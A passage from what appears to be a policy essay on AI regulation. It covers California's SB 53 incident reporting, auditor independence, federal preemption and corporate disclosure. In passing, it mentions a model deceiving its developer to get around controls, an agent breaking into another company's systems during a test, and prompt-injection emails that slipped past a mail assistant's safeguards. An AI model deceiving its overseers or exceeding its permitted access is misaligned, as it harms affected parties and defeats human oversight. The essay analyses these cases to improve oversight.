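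The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of SB 53 largely supports this. Officials receive incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but the law doesn't provide for routine inspections.

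The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. If an agent breaks into another company's systems during a test and causes $20 million of damage but no injuries, the developer might not have to report it, because the loss is far below $1 billion. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. From 2027 California will publish a yearly report on incidents, but the data will be anonymised and combined, so customers won't learn which companies had them.

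More auditing would help only if the auditors are independent. Evaluators sign contracts with the companies they examine. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan described this as a possible conflict of interest. Illinois forbids auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the audit's result. But an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. A state could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor itself and billing the developer.

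Experts also move between the institutions involved. Since finishing work on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they don't make its findings wrong, but they suggest that auditors with enough expertise and no ties to the industry will be hard to find.

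California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register, and an auditing firm can't assign anyone who was responsible for the same work at the audited company in the previous 12 months. A later order from Governor Gavin Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The laws don't require developers to commission an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes.

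On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that go much further. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are proposals, and a future federal law could affect them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. One of its sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). As of early December, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that an industry representative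 was still asking for one national standard and that a Utah legislator opposed broad limits on the states.

### How much should companies disclose?

More disclosure would let customers compare products and let researchers find errors in a company's reasoning. Other developers could also learn from it. After OpenAI explained how it had missed sycophancy, for example, any company could add a test for it without repeating the mistake. A company may also think harder about its reasons for a launch if it knows outsiders will read them.

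The security argument against disclosure is strongest for details that an attacker could use immediately. If the mail assistant's company published the two emails that got past its safeguards, criminals could copy them. Published test questions can also contaminate the training data of later models. Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy too, since a detailed account of a model's safeguards could save a competitor months of work. Under the Seoul commitments, which allowed for both concerns, companies should still share the more detailed information with their home governments.

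These objections don't justify withholding everything. The company could publish the number of hostile emails that succeeded and keep the emails' wording secret, or release the wording once a fix works. It could also let an auditor read the full risk register. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding information that is embarrassing but of little use to a competitor, such as the fact that a safety team opposed the launch.

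Companies may also respond to compulsory disclosure by writing less down. The lawsuit over Meta's chatbots already illustrates this danger. Giving auditors confidential access reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a court can still order a company to hand over its records. So a law that requires publication should probably also specify which records a company must keep, including the names of the people who accepted each risk and their reasons.
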